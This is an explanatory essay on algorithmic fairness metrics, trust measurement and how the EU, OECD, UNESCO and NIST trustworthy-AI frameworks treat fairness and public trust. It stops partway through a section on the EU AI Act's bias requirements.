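# Fairness in trustworthy AI: what the frameworks require and whether it affects public trust

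## What fairness, trust and trustworthiness mean

Governments, companies and standards bodies call artificial intelligence trustworthy when it meets a set of requirements, such as safety, transparency, accountability and fairness. Fairness matters most in systems that help distribute benefits and burdens, such as loans, job interviews and bail. Most guidelines for trustworthy AI require it, and many also say that meeting the requirements will raise public trust, which will lead people to accept and use the technology.

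"Trust" and "fairness" both need defining. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, found that the literature leaves "trust" vague, and that authors who use the word often mean trust by different people in different things. "Fairness" is just as vague. It can refer to a ratio that an auditor computes from thousands of decisions, or to a rejected applicant's opinion of a single decision.

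### Fairness as a property of a system

Algorithmic fairness is the property of a system whose treatment of people or groups meets a stated standard of justice or non-discrimination. People disagree about the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* holds that the term has no special moral meaning, and that arguments about it concern when the use of an algorithm is fair in the ordinary sense. Some of those arguments compare how different people or groups fare, while others don't depend on comparison. For example, a woman judged on wrong data, or by a process nobody can explain, has grounds for complaint even if the system treated everyone else the same way.

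Computer scientists have mostly worked on fairness metrics, which are formulas that compare a system's decisions or errors across groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) explains that hiding race or sex from a system does not ensure fairness, because a model can usually infer the missing attribute from the remaining data. For example, a postcode can indicate race.

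Three metrics come up again and again. Take a lender, and let D = 1 mean that the lender approves an application, Y = 1 that the applicant would repay, and G the applicant's group, A or B. P(D = 1 | G = A) is then the share of group A that gets approval. Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, means equal true positive rates (the share of good payers whom the lender approves) and equal false positive rates (the share of defaulters whom it approves):

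P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

A looser version, equal opportunity, keeps only the first of these two equations, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. Predictive parity turns the condition round and looks at the people who got approval. The same share of them must repay in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

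*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives this definition for criminal defendants, except that the system's positive prediction there, "high risk", is the unwelcome one.

### A loan example

Suppose 1,000 people in each group apply for a loan. In group A, 800 would repay, and in group B, 600 would. In both groups, the lender's system approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

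| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
| Approved, and would repay | 720 | 540 |
| Approved, and would default | 40 | 80 |
| All approvals | 760 | 620 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 62% |
| Share of approvals that repay | 94.7% | 87.1% |

Equalised odds holds exactly. Demographic parity fails by 14 percentage points, and predictive parity fails too, since an approval is a weaker sign of repayment in group B. The lender can truthfully say that its system makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups. A critic can just as truthfully say that group B gets fewer loans. (The example also assumes knowledge that no real lender has: it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.)

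Regulators have sometimes wanted a single cut-off. The best-known is the "four-fifths rule" in the hiring-test guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978). If one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, enforcement agencies will generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. This is the guidelines' term for disparate impact, which means a worse result for one group than for another, whether or not anyone intended it. The rule does not cover lending, but the same calculation can be applied to it. Here the lender would pass, because 62% divided by 76% is 0.82, which is above the 0.80 threshold.

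If the lender had a perfect system, it would approve all 800 good payers in group A, all 600 in group B and nobody else. Equalised odds and predictive parity would both hold, but the approval ratio would fall to 0.75, so the lender would fail demographic parity. One of Hardt and colleagues' main objections to demographic parity is that it rules out even a perfectly accurate predictor when repayment rates differ between groups. They add that a lender can satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. The first objection is weaker if past injustice caused the difference in repayment or if the repayment records are skewed. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring and university admissions.

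The EEOC's rule was never meant to settle whether a test is discriminatory. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are tiny. An employer can also defend a test that has adverse impact by validating it, for instance by showing that it predicts job performance. The rule's legal standing has also weakened. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US executive branch on law, issued an opinion on 9 June 2026 that called the guidelines an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal ban on discrimination at work. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC plans a final rescission in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

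### Why the metrics conflict

The metrics conflict because groups A and B have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who would actually repay (80% and 60%). The lender could not have avoided this conflict by building the system more carefully.

Chouldechova shows this with one equation. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the share of approvals that repay, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Then

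FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A the right-hand side is 4 × 0.056 × 0.9, and for group B it is 1.5 × 0.148 × 0.9. Both equal 0.2, the false positive rate in each group. Suppose the lender wants predictive parity, and raises the repayment share in group B to group A's 94.7% while still approving 90% of good payers. The false positive rate in group B must then be 0.075, which means the lender can approve only 30 of the group's 400 defaulters. It approves 40 of the 200 in group A, so equalised odds no longer holds. When base rates differ, a lender that approves anyone can satisfy both metrics only if it never approves a defaulter.

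Demographic parity also generally conflicts with equal TPR and FPR when base rates differ. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). Here that is 0.2 × 0.7, or the 14 points in the table. The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or the system approves good payers and defaulters at the same rate, which would make it no better than random selection at telling them apart.

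Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for systems that output a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions for fairness. The first is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that about 70% of the people who get a score of 0.7 should turn out positive in each group. The other two are balance conditions, which require the average score to be the same in both groups among people who turn out positive, and likewise among people who turn out negative. All three can hold together only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Approximate fairness does not help much, because a system that nearly satisfies all three conditions must be close to one of these two cases. The theorem also applies to human judgement, because the proof does not depend on who or what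 assigns the scores.

Both papers arose from a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that each side was right about its own metric. Because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% among the black defendants and 39% among the white defendants, a tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. She also showed that if a court gives everyone labelled high-risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, the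 average gap in penalties between the groups, among defendants who would not reoffend, is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates.

The theorems prove that certain statistics cannot all be equal. This makes fairness impossible only if fairness requires all of them to be equal, so the result's common name, "the impossibility of fairness", overstates it. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, thinks that calibration within groups is the only statistical condition fairness requires, which would remove the dilemma. Other critics doubt that any formula can settle what is fair. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) treats the conflict as a reason to move from formal to substantive fairness. Hardt and colleagues give a technical reason for similar caution by proving that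 no test based only on the decision, the outcome and the group can distinguish some situations that people would intuitively judge differently. Their own metric and the others discussed here all have this limit. Chouldechova herself writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

### Perceived fairness

Perceived fairness is how fair an algorithm seems to the people affected by its decisions. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, using categories from the psychology of justice, which *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) presents alongside formal fairness metrics. Distributive fairness concerns whether the outcome fits a norm such as equality, need or reward in proportion to merit. Procedural fairness concerns whether the decision process was consistent, impartial and open. Interactional fairness covers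 respectful treatment and adequate explanation, and the explanation part is called informational fairness.

An applicant who is refused a loan may accept that people with her level of debt should get smaller loans, but object that the system looked at her postcode and resent a letter that gave no reasons. Fairness metrics address at most the first of these judgements. Lindermayr and colleagues see a similarity between demographic parity and distributive fairness, but find that formal metrics fall short on respect, explanation and the right to contest a decision. Meeting a metric can also create a procedural grievance. Hardt and colleagues describe one way to reach equalised odds, which is to take an existing credit score and apply a different cut-off to each group. An applicant who learns of this may well think it unfair.

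Outcome favourability, which is whether the decision went the way the person wanted, is different from fairness. People who got a loan have a reason to think well of the system that approved it. A study that asks about fairness without recording which participants got the decision they wanted may be measuring satisfaction instead.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The most common definition of trust in this field comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust between people in organisations. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. That willingness depends on three perceived qualities: ability (the skill to do the job), benevolence (meaning well by you, and not only out of self-interest) and integrity (honesty, consistency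 and a sense of justice). Fairness fits most naturally under integrity, but a lender whose system works badly for group B also gives members of that group a reason to doubt its ability.

A definition of trust made for people may not suit software. Software has no intentions, so it is unclear what benevolence would mean for it, and the information-systems researcher Harrison McKnight and colleagues replaced the three qualities with functionality, reliability and helpfulness. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 questionnaire studies and found that thirteen started from the 1995 definition and another thirteen gave no clear definition. Some definitions include the supposed effects of trust. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) quotes one that defines trust as people's willingness to accept AI and believe its suggestions.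 A study using that definition could not test whether trust leads people to accept AI, because willingness to accept it is already part of the definition.

Trust is a person's attitude toward a system or institution, while trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make the system or institution deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. People can trust a system that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does. Knowles and colleagues point to research on automation bias, in which people defer to a machine when the information conflicts, and on algorithm aversion, in which people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Warranted trust is trust that matches how trustworthy the system is. More trust is therefore not always an improvement, because if the lender's system is bad, the applicants who distrust it have judged it correctly.

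Knowles and colleagues distinguish between trust in the technology, trust in the organisation that builds or deploys it, and trust in the wider structures, such as laws and regulators, that hold the organisation to account. Trust in an AI system depends partly on how trustworthy the organisation behind it seems, and people who lose trust in an algorithm may also lose trust in the organisation. Still, one kind of trust is not a proxy for another, since an applicant can trust her bank but distrust its scoring model, or distrust both but count on the courts to correct them.

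The person who trusts an AI system may be a user, such as a loan officer who reads an applicant's score, or a subject, such as the applicant. A loan officer who distrusts the system can ignore it, but the applicant usually cannot and may not know it exists. Public trust, which guidelines are meant to increase, is trust across a whole population, including many people who will only ever be subjects.

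### How researchers measure trust

The cheapest way to measure trust is with a single survey question, such as "How much do you trust banks to use AI in lending?" Pollsters can ask thousands of people in many countries, but the answers are hard to interpret because one respondent may be thinking of the software, another of banks and a third of the government.

A scale combines the answers to several questions about the same thing. This reduces the effect of random error in any one answer and lets the questions cover ability and integrity separately, which is why Aquilino and colleagues included only studies with multi-item questionnaires in their review. But two scales can share the name "trust" and differ in content. Of the 45 studies, 43 measured cognitive aspects of trust such as competence or reliability, but only 24 measured affective ones such as benevolence or care. A change in a system's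 fairness might shift answers about benevolence without changing answers about reliability, so whether a study finds an effect can depend on the scale it uses.

Other researchers measure trust by what people do. In advice-taking experiments, a participant makes an estimate, sees the algorithm's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is how far the participant moved toward the algorithm's estimate, divided by the gap between the two initial estimates. Someone who starts at 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of 0.5. This measure is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer, but it mostly reflects confidence in the algorithm's accuracy. A participant who knows nothing about the subject may also follow advice she does not much trust.

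A trust game measures trust by how much money one player sends to another. The first player receives a sum and decides how much of it to send, the experimenter multiplies that amount (usually by three), and the second player decides how much to give back. When an algorithm replaces or advises the second player, the game comes close to the 1995 definition of trust, because the sender is vulnerable to losing money. However, the amount sent also depends on how much the sender minds risk, and the sender can choose how much to risk, while a person subject to a bail or welfare algorithm cannot.

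### From a metric to acceptance

The claim that fairness will raise trust, and that trust will raise acceptance, therefore depends on four steps in sequence, each of which can happen without the next: a system meets a fairness metric, people perceive it as fair, they trust it, and they accept or use it.

A system can meet a fairness metric without people perceiving it as fair. The lender in the example refuses exactly a tenth of the applicants in each group who would have repaid (80 in group A and 60 in group B), but each of them sees only their own refusal and cannot tell that the rates are equal. Knowles and colleagues also note that lay ideas of fairness do not always match the statistical ones. If nobody publishes error rates by group, people may even think well of a system that fails every metric.

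A system can also seem fair without being trusted. Drawing lots for loans satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds, and many people would call it fair, but no depositor would trust it to pick borrowers. Trust also doesn't determine whether people use a system. Someone who needs a loan and can reach only one bank will use that bank's system whatever she thinks of it, while someone who trusts the system completely may still prefer to talk to a person.

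It is uncertain whether people judge a system fair before they trust it. Lindermayr and colleagues propose, without data so far, that trust in the developer or the institution shapes how fair people judge a system to be, and that accepting the system can later influence that judgement. If so, people may call their bank's algorithm fair because they already trust the bank. A survey in which perceived fairness and trust rise together cannot show which one produces the other. An experiment can, if it changes only how fair the system is or what people know about its fairness.

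## How guidelines for trustworthy AI list fairness

Guidelines for trustworthy AI list principles for the people who build and use AI systems, and they are mostly voluntary. Four of the best known come from public bodies. All four include fairness, but none specifies which fairness metric a system should meet.

The earliest of the four is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), published on 8 April 2019. The Commission had set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, and Nathalie Smuha coordinated the group's work. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Smuha (2019) writes that the Commission wanted two documents from the group, one on ethics and one on policy and investment. A draft of the ethics guidelines drew more than 500 comments. The final version describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical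 and robust.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, adopted its own principles the following month. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard agreed between governments. The OECD revised it in 2023 and again in May 2024, partly to account for generative AI. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but countries that sign up to one are expected to do their best to carry it out.

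UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in 2021. All 193 member states adopted its text, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The most recent of the four is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. NIST wrote it under a 2020 law as a voluntary resource for organisations of any size or sector, and is now revising it on instructions from the White House.

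### Where fairness stands in the lists

The European group listed fairness as both an ethical principle and a requirement. Altiorem's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, a summary of the group's document, gives four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can find out how a system works and why it decides as it does. The group turned these principles into seven requirements: human oversight; technical robustness; privacy; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; environmental and social wellbeing; and accountability.

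The OECD includes fairness in the second of its five AI principles rather than giving it a separate one. That principle is headed "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values ...". The text below the heading lists fairness among many other values, between diversity and social justice. Fairness was more prominent before the 2024 revision, when the heading was "Human-centred values and fairness".

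UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists "fairness and non-discrimination" third among its principles, after proportionality and safety. NIST lists fairness last of seven characteristics, but the list is not a ranking, except that being valid and reliable comes first. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter of NIST's framework that describes the characteristics, treats being valid and reliable as necessary for trustworthiness and as the base for the other characteristics. It also calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics" and gives a highly secure but unfair system as an example of an undesirable one. By this standard, a lender could not make up for an unfair credit model by securing it against hackers.

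NIST's *Crosswalk*, a draft table that matches the framework's characteristics to the terms in other documents, shows how the wording differs. NIST's own term is "fair – with harmful bias managed". The nearest match in the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, was "non-discrimination", and in a 2020 US executive order on AI in federal agencies it was the requirement that AI be lawful and respect the nation's values. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in 2022, had several matching phrases, including protection against algorithmic discrimination, "proactive assessment of equity in design" and accessibility. These phrases do not all mean the same thing. For example, a system could comply with every law on discrimination without anyone having assessed its design for equity.

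### What the guidelines mean by fairness

The European group came closest to defining fairness. It acknowledged that people interpret fairness in many ways, then said it has "both a substantive and a procedural dimension". The substantive dimension concerns results. *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a commentary on the group's guidelines, explains it chiefly as non-discrimination. The group also called for a just distribution of benefits and costs. The procedural dimension means that people should be able to contest a decision that goes against them and get redress, which is possible only if someone is accountable for the decision and can explain how it was made.

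This division resembles psychologists' distinction between distributive and procedural fairness, but the European version sets a standard for systems, while psychologists study people's judgements. A lender could satisfy one part and not the other if its approval rates were well balanced between groups A and B but refused applicants had nobody to appeal to.

The group's requirement based on this principle is broader still. *Fairness, diversity and non-discrimination*, from the EU-funded PANELFIT project on the ethics and law of information technology, quotes the requirement. It calls for inclusion and diversity throughout a system's life cycle, the involvement of everyone affected, "equal access through inclusive design processes" and equal treatment. Fairness here also covers who takes part in the design and whether disabled people can use the result.

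The OECD Recommendation defines five terms, including "AI system", "AI actors" and "stakeholders", but it does not define fairness or the other values in its second principle. Several things that the European group counts as fairness appear elsewhere in the OECD text under other names, so a search for the word "fairness" would miss them. The first principle includes reducing economic, social and gender inequalities. Under the third, on transparency, people whom a system adversely affects should get enough information to challenge its output, which is close to the European procedural dimension. The fifth, on accountability, lists harmful bias among the risks that organisations should manage.

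Leaving "fairness" undefined made it easier for governments with different discrimination laws to agree, but it also means that they agreed on little of substance. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system in their laws, frameworks and guidance. The OECD has no similar definition of fairness for them to use.

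UNESCO's version of fairness is broader than the other three. Besides covering discrimination and biased decisions, it calls for the benefits of AI to be available to everyone and addresses gaps between rich and poor countries. Comparing a single system's error rates across groups can't show whether either of these further requirements is met. If a company built a credit model that satisfied equalised odds but offered it only in countries with good data, poorer countries could still object under UNESCO's principle.

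NIST is the most cautious. It says that fairness "includes concerns for equality and equity", which describes the subject without setting a standard. It warns that standards of fairness are hard to define because perceptions of fairness differ between cultures and may change with the application. Its phrase "with harmful bias managed" sets a more practical goal than fairness itself, because an organisation can find and reduce a bias without first deciding what a fair society would look like.

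NIST states that systems in which harmful biases have been mitigated "are not necessarily fair". It gives the example of a system that makes roughly balanced predictions across demographic groups but is inaccessible to disabled people or worsens existing disparities. Critics make a similar objection to fairness metrics.

NIST also uses "bias" in a wider sense than most statisticians do. It separates three kinds, and says that each can occur without prejudice or any intent to discriminate:

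- Systemic bias comes from institutions and society. If banks avoided certain neighbourhoods for decades, the loan records from those years will reflect it.
- Computational and statistical bias comes from the data and the algorithm, often because the sample does not represent the population. A model trained on few applicants from group B may predict their repayment badly.
- Human-cognitive bias arises when people interpret what a system produces or decide what it is for. A loan officer might accept a low score without question for one applicant and look for reasons to overrule it for another.

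The classification comes from an earlier NIST report, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that efforts to reduce bias had focused on the computational kind, such as unrepresentative datasets, and had overlooked the other two. An organisation that corrects its training data has dealt with one source of unfairness, but it may not gain the trust of the people subject to its decisions if they are more concerned about the others.

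### What organisations should do

The European guidelines include an assessment list, a set of questions that organisations can ask themselves to put the principles into practice. The group published a revised list in 2020, after organisations had tried out the first. The questions on fairness include whether the organisation has a working definition of fairness, whether it considered other definitions before choosing that one, and whether it uses quantitative analysis or metrics to test the definition.

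These are good questions, but they leave the main decision, which fairness metric to use, to the organisation. One lender could adopt equalised odds and another demographic parity. The two metrics usually conflict, but each lender could measure its chosen metric, answer yes to every question and truthfully say that it had followed the list.

The OECD is less specific. It calls on everyone with an active role in an AI system's life to put in place "mechanisms and safeguards" suited to the context, such as human oversight. It also asks them to manage risks systematically at each stage and to keep records of data, processes and decisions so that others can analyse what the system did. These records would help anyone who suspected discrimination investigate it. The OECD also asks governments to consider investing in open datasets that are representative and respect privacy, so that developers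 have better training data.

NIST organises its practical advice into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation assigns responsibilities, works out the context and risks, measures the risks, and acts on them. NIST's *Measure*, part of a companion playbook, tells organisations to choose metrics for the most significant risks first, and to document any risks or characteristics that "will not – or cannot – be measured".

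A lender with no data on its applicants' ethnicity, for example, should record that it cannot compare error rates by ethnicity. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and acceptable thresholds to human judgement.

NIST also acknowledges that the characteristics can conflict. Making a system easier to interpret may reduce its accuracy or expose private information. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which NIST notes can affect decisions about fairness. If a lender has few records from group B, adding random noise to protect those applicants' privacy could make its predictions about them less accurate. Analysis can measure such a trade-off, but NIST says it cannot determine how an organisation should resolve it. That depends on the values at stake, and the organisation should be open about its choice and able to justify it.

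### The claim about public trust

NIST states the link between trustworthiness and trust most clearly. Its executive summary says that organisations that understand and manage AI's risks will help make their systems more trustworthy, which will "cultivate public trust". The summary cites no source for this, although it cites international standards for its definitions of social responsibility and sustainability.

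The sentence contains two causal claims. The first is that managing risks makes a system more trustworthy, which is close to true by definition because NIST describes trustworthiness in terms of characteristics that risk management is supposed to improve. The second is that people trust a system more when it is more trustworthy. This is a claim about how people behave, and it could be false, since customers who never hear that a bank has corrected its model have no new reason to trust it.

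NIST supplies part of the missing step when it says that transparency increases confidence in a system by helping people understand it. It gives no evidence for that either, and transparency could lower confidence if it shows people that the system is biased. NIST's passage on fairness does not mention trust.

The OECD's claim is more about adoption. In its Recommendation, the OECD calls trust "a key enabler of digital transformation" and the trustworthiness of AI systems a key factor in their spread. It also hopes to make trustworthiness something companies compete on. Trust was already a goal in May 2018, when the OECD committee in charge agreed to form an expert group to work out principles that would "foster trust in and adoption of AI".

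The OECD says in its background note that its work since 2016 demonstrated the need for a stable policy environment that encourages trust and adoption. That work included a forum, an international conference and studies of AI's economic and social effects. The note mentions no test of whether people trust a system more when it is fairer.

The European group made a similar but more careful argument. It called trustworthiness a prerequisite for people and societies to develop and use AI, which is a weaker claim than saying trustworthiness causes them to do so, and warned that uptake might suffer without it. UNESCO directs its values, principles and policy areas at "promoting trustworthiness in all AI systems", which concerns what systems should be like rather than public opinion.

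The four texts treat fairness as one part of trustworthiness and claim that trustworthiness as a whole produces trust or adoption. None claims that fairness raises trust on its own. The claim about trustworthiness could be true even if fairness contributed nothing, for instance if people cared only about accuracy and safety.

*The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which draws on a discussion among heads of interdisciplinary institutes at George Washington University, argues that there is also no widespread agreement on what "trustworthy AI" as a whole means, even though governments around the world have adopted it as a goal. It attributes this to different worldviews rather than to a technical gap that a better definition would fill. If that is right, two governments could both announce that they had made AI more trustworthy and mean different things by it.

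### How often guidelines mention fairness and trust

The most widely cited count of AI guidelines found that they mention fairness much more often than trust. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI, most of them published after 2016. Of these, companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The researchers coded the contents by hand and grouped them under eleven principles.

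| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 71% |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | 49% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% |
| Trust | 28 | 33% |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% |

The gap between 81% and 33% is partly a result of the coding. "Justice and fairness" combines more than a dozen terms, including equality, diversity, bias, discrimination, accessibility, remedy and redress, while "trust" covers only one. A document that mentioned only the right to challenge a decision would count under "justice and fairness". The table therefore shows that most guidelines mention the broad subject of justice, but it doesn't show that 81% of them require fairness in any one sense.

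The documents also differed in emphasis. Companies wrote about discrimination much less often than about fairness or unwanted bias. This may be because discrimination is a legal term with consequences, though Jobin and colleagues do not say so. Public bodies paid particular attention to AI's effect on jobs. Some documents proposed technical standards as the way to promote justice, and others preferred testing and audits, stronger rights of appeal, or a more diverse workforce. Data protection offices favoured audits. Jobin and colleagues point out that collecting ever larger and more diverse datasets to remove bias is hard to reconcile with another principle, giving people more control over their data.

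The 28 documents that discussed trust differed on whom or what people should trust. Some called for trustworthy technology, some for trustworthy developers and organisations, and some stressed the trust of customers. Their suggestions for building trust included education, reliability, accountability, monitoring, and making systems transparent or understandable. The only suggestion directly linked to fairness was a "Certificate of Fairness", although some documents also suggested avoiding harm, which can include discrimination.

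One document warned against excessive trust in AI, and Jobin and colleagues report that a few argued that trust may reduce scrutiny and weaken the obligations of companies that produce AI. Private-sector documents were especially likely to favour building trust through education and awareness campaigns. Such campaigns could raise trust without changing the AI systems, and the extra trust would be unwarranted if those systems were unfair.

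The sample is good evidence of what mostly Western institutions were writing up to 2019, but weaker evidence of a global consensus. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) reports that a document had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek to qualify. The United States and the United Kingdom supplied 34 of the 84 documents. The list includes India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but not China or any single country in Africa or South America. The count also predates the UNESCO and NIST texts.

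### Fairness in national policy and in research

A later comparison found that governments write about fairness more consistently than researchers do. For *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) read ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Fairness was one of six terms that appeared in the guidance of all five countries, along with accountability, explainability, privacy, security and transparency.

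The countries meant somewhat different things by fairness. Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States connected it with preventing discrimination and gave the people affected a role in judging whether a system is fair. Only Japan named specific categories to protect, such as race, gender, nationality, age and religion. Canada relied on procedural fairness, an established idea in its administrative law, and did not discuss discrimination under this heading. Procedural fairness gives anyone who applies for a government benefit or decision a right to an impartial decision-maker, a hearing, reasons for the decision and no undue delay.

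A decision could therefore be fair in the Canadian sense even if the system approved one group far less often than another, and fair under Japan's principles even if the applicant was not told the reasons for it. Toney-Wails and colleagues nevertheless consider the differences between countries modest and think governments could overcome them.

A search of the titles and abstracts of 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 found 322,209 that used at least one of thirteen terms based on NIST's framework. Reliability, robustness, safety, security and bias were the most common. Fairness was among the five least common, along with accountability, resilience, transparency and explainability. In 2021, reliability appeared in 14,812 papers and accountability in 276.

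These numbers exaggerate the difference between the two communities. The researchers chose policy documents that discussed ethical or trustworthy AI substantially, but the other group included any paper that contained a single term. They read the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each term. About a third of the "reliability" papers were about using AI to make something else reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. Nearly two-thirds of the "bias" papers used the word in a technical sense, as in the "weights and biases" of a neural network, and the rest dealt with racial or gender bias or with ways to address bias. Most of the fairness papers used the word much as NIST does.

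Of the 50 most cited papers that mentioned trust, 40 also used another of the terms, most often privacy, security or explainability, and less often fairness. Similarly, the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues studied tended to mention qualities other than fairness when they discussed how to earn trust.

Researchers who specialise in AI ethics pay fairness more attention. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from two conferences, AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency). Of the 241 papers that used the word "trustworthiness", 43 dealt with it in substance and were kept for the review. Even at these specialist conferences, fairness was an intended value in fewer than half of the papers kept, 19 of the 43. Transparency was an intended value in 26 and accountability in 12.

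The review also found that researchers often confuse trust with trustworthiness when they measure them. Some papers used questionnaires or recorded how far people relied on a system, which measures what people think or do. Others used technical measures such as precision, which describe the system. Both presented their results as measurements of trustworthiness, with little theory to connect the two. In 34 of the 43 papers, Mehrotra and colleagues found no explicit attempt to verify or validate the measurements. They explain in the version published in March 2026 that they deliberately left out papers that discussed trustworthiness without measuring it or putting it into practice, so purely theoretical work does not account for this result.

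Many of the 43 papers gave compliance with regulations and guidelines, including those of the European group, as a reason for studying trustworthiness. Mehrotra and colleagues object that this can turn trustworthiness into a checklist. It also limits what such papers can show about the guidelines' claim that fairness leads people to trust a system, since a study that counts fairness as part of trustworthiness because a guideline lists it has not tested that claim.

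## How fairness passed from guidelines into laws and standards

The European Union's AI Act turned some of the expert group's voluntary principles into legal duties. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its main rules on bias will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 1 keeps the guidelines' aim of promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI. Unlike the guidelines, the Act will let authorities fine a company that breaks the rules for high-risk systems up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

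The Act's preamble mentions fairness. *Recital 27* lists the group's seven principles, including "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", and describes them as non-binding. In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, *Recital 7* adds that the rules for high-risk systems should take the group's guidelines into account. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but they do not impose obligations on companies. Articles 10, 15 and 27 contain most of the Act's fairness requirements, but they refer to bias, discrimination and fundamental rights rather than using the word "fairness".

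The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, including social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems, which are either parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, policing and credit scoring. The duties fall partly on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and partly on the deployer, which uses it. If the lender in the loan example bought its model from a software company, the software company would be the provider and the lender would be the deployer.

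### What providers must do about bias

Under Article 10, a provider must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must be "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. The data must also suit the place and setting of use, so a software company that trained its model on Finnish borrowers would need to do more work on its data before selling the model to a bank in Portugal.

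Better data would help if the company had too few records from group B, but it would not resolve the conflict between fairness metrics. Even a perfectly representative dataset would show different repayment rates in the two groups. The Act does not define bias, so the provider has to decide whether the 14-point approval gap in the loan example counts as bias. Discrimination law gives some guidance, but European courts apply it case by case, let companies justify some gaps, and use no general numerical limit.

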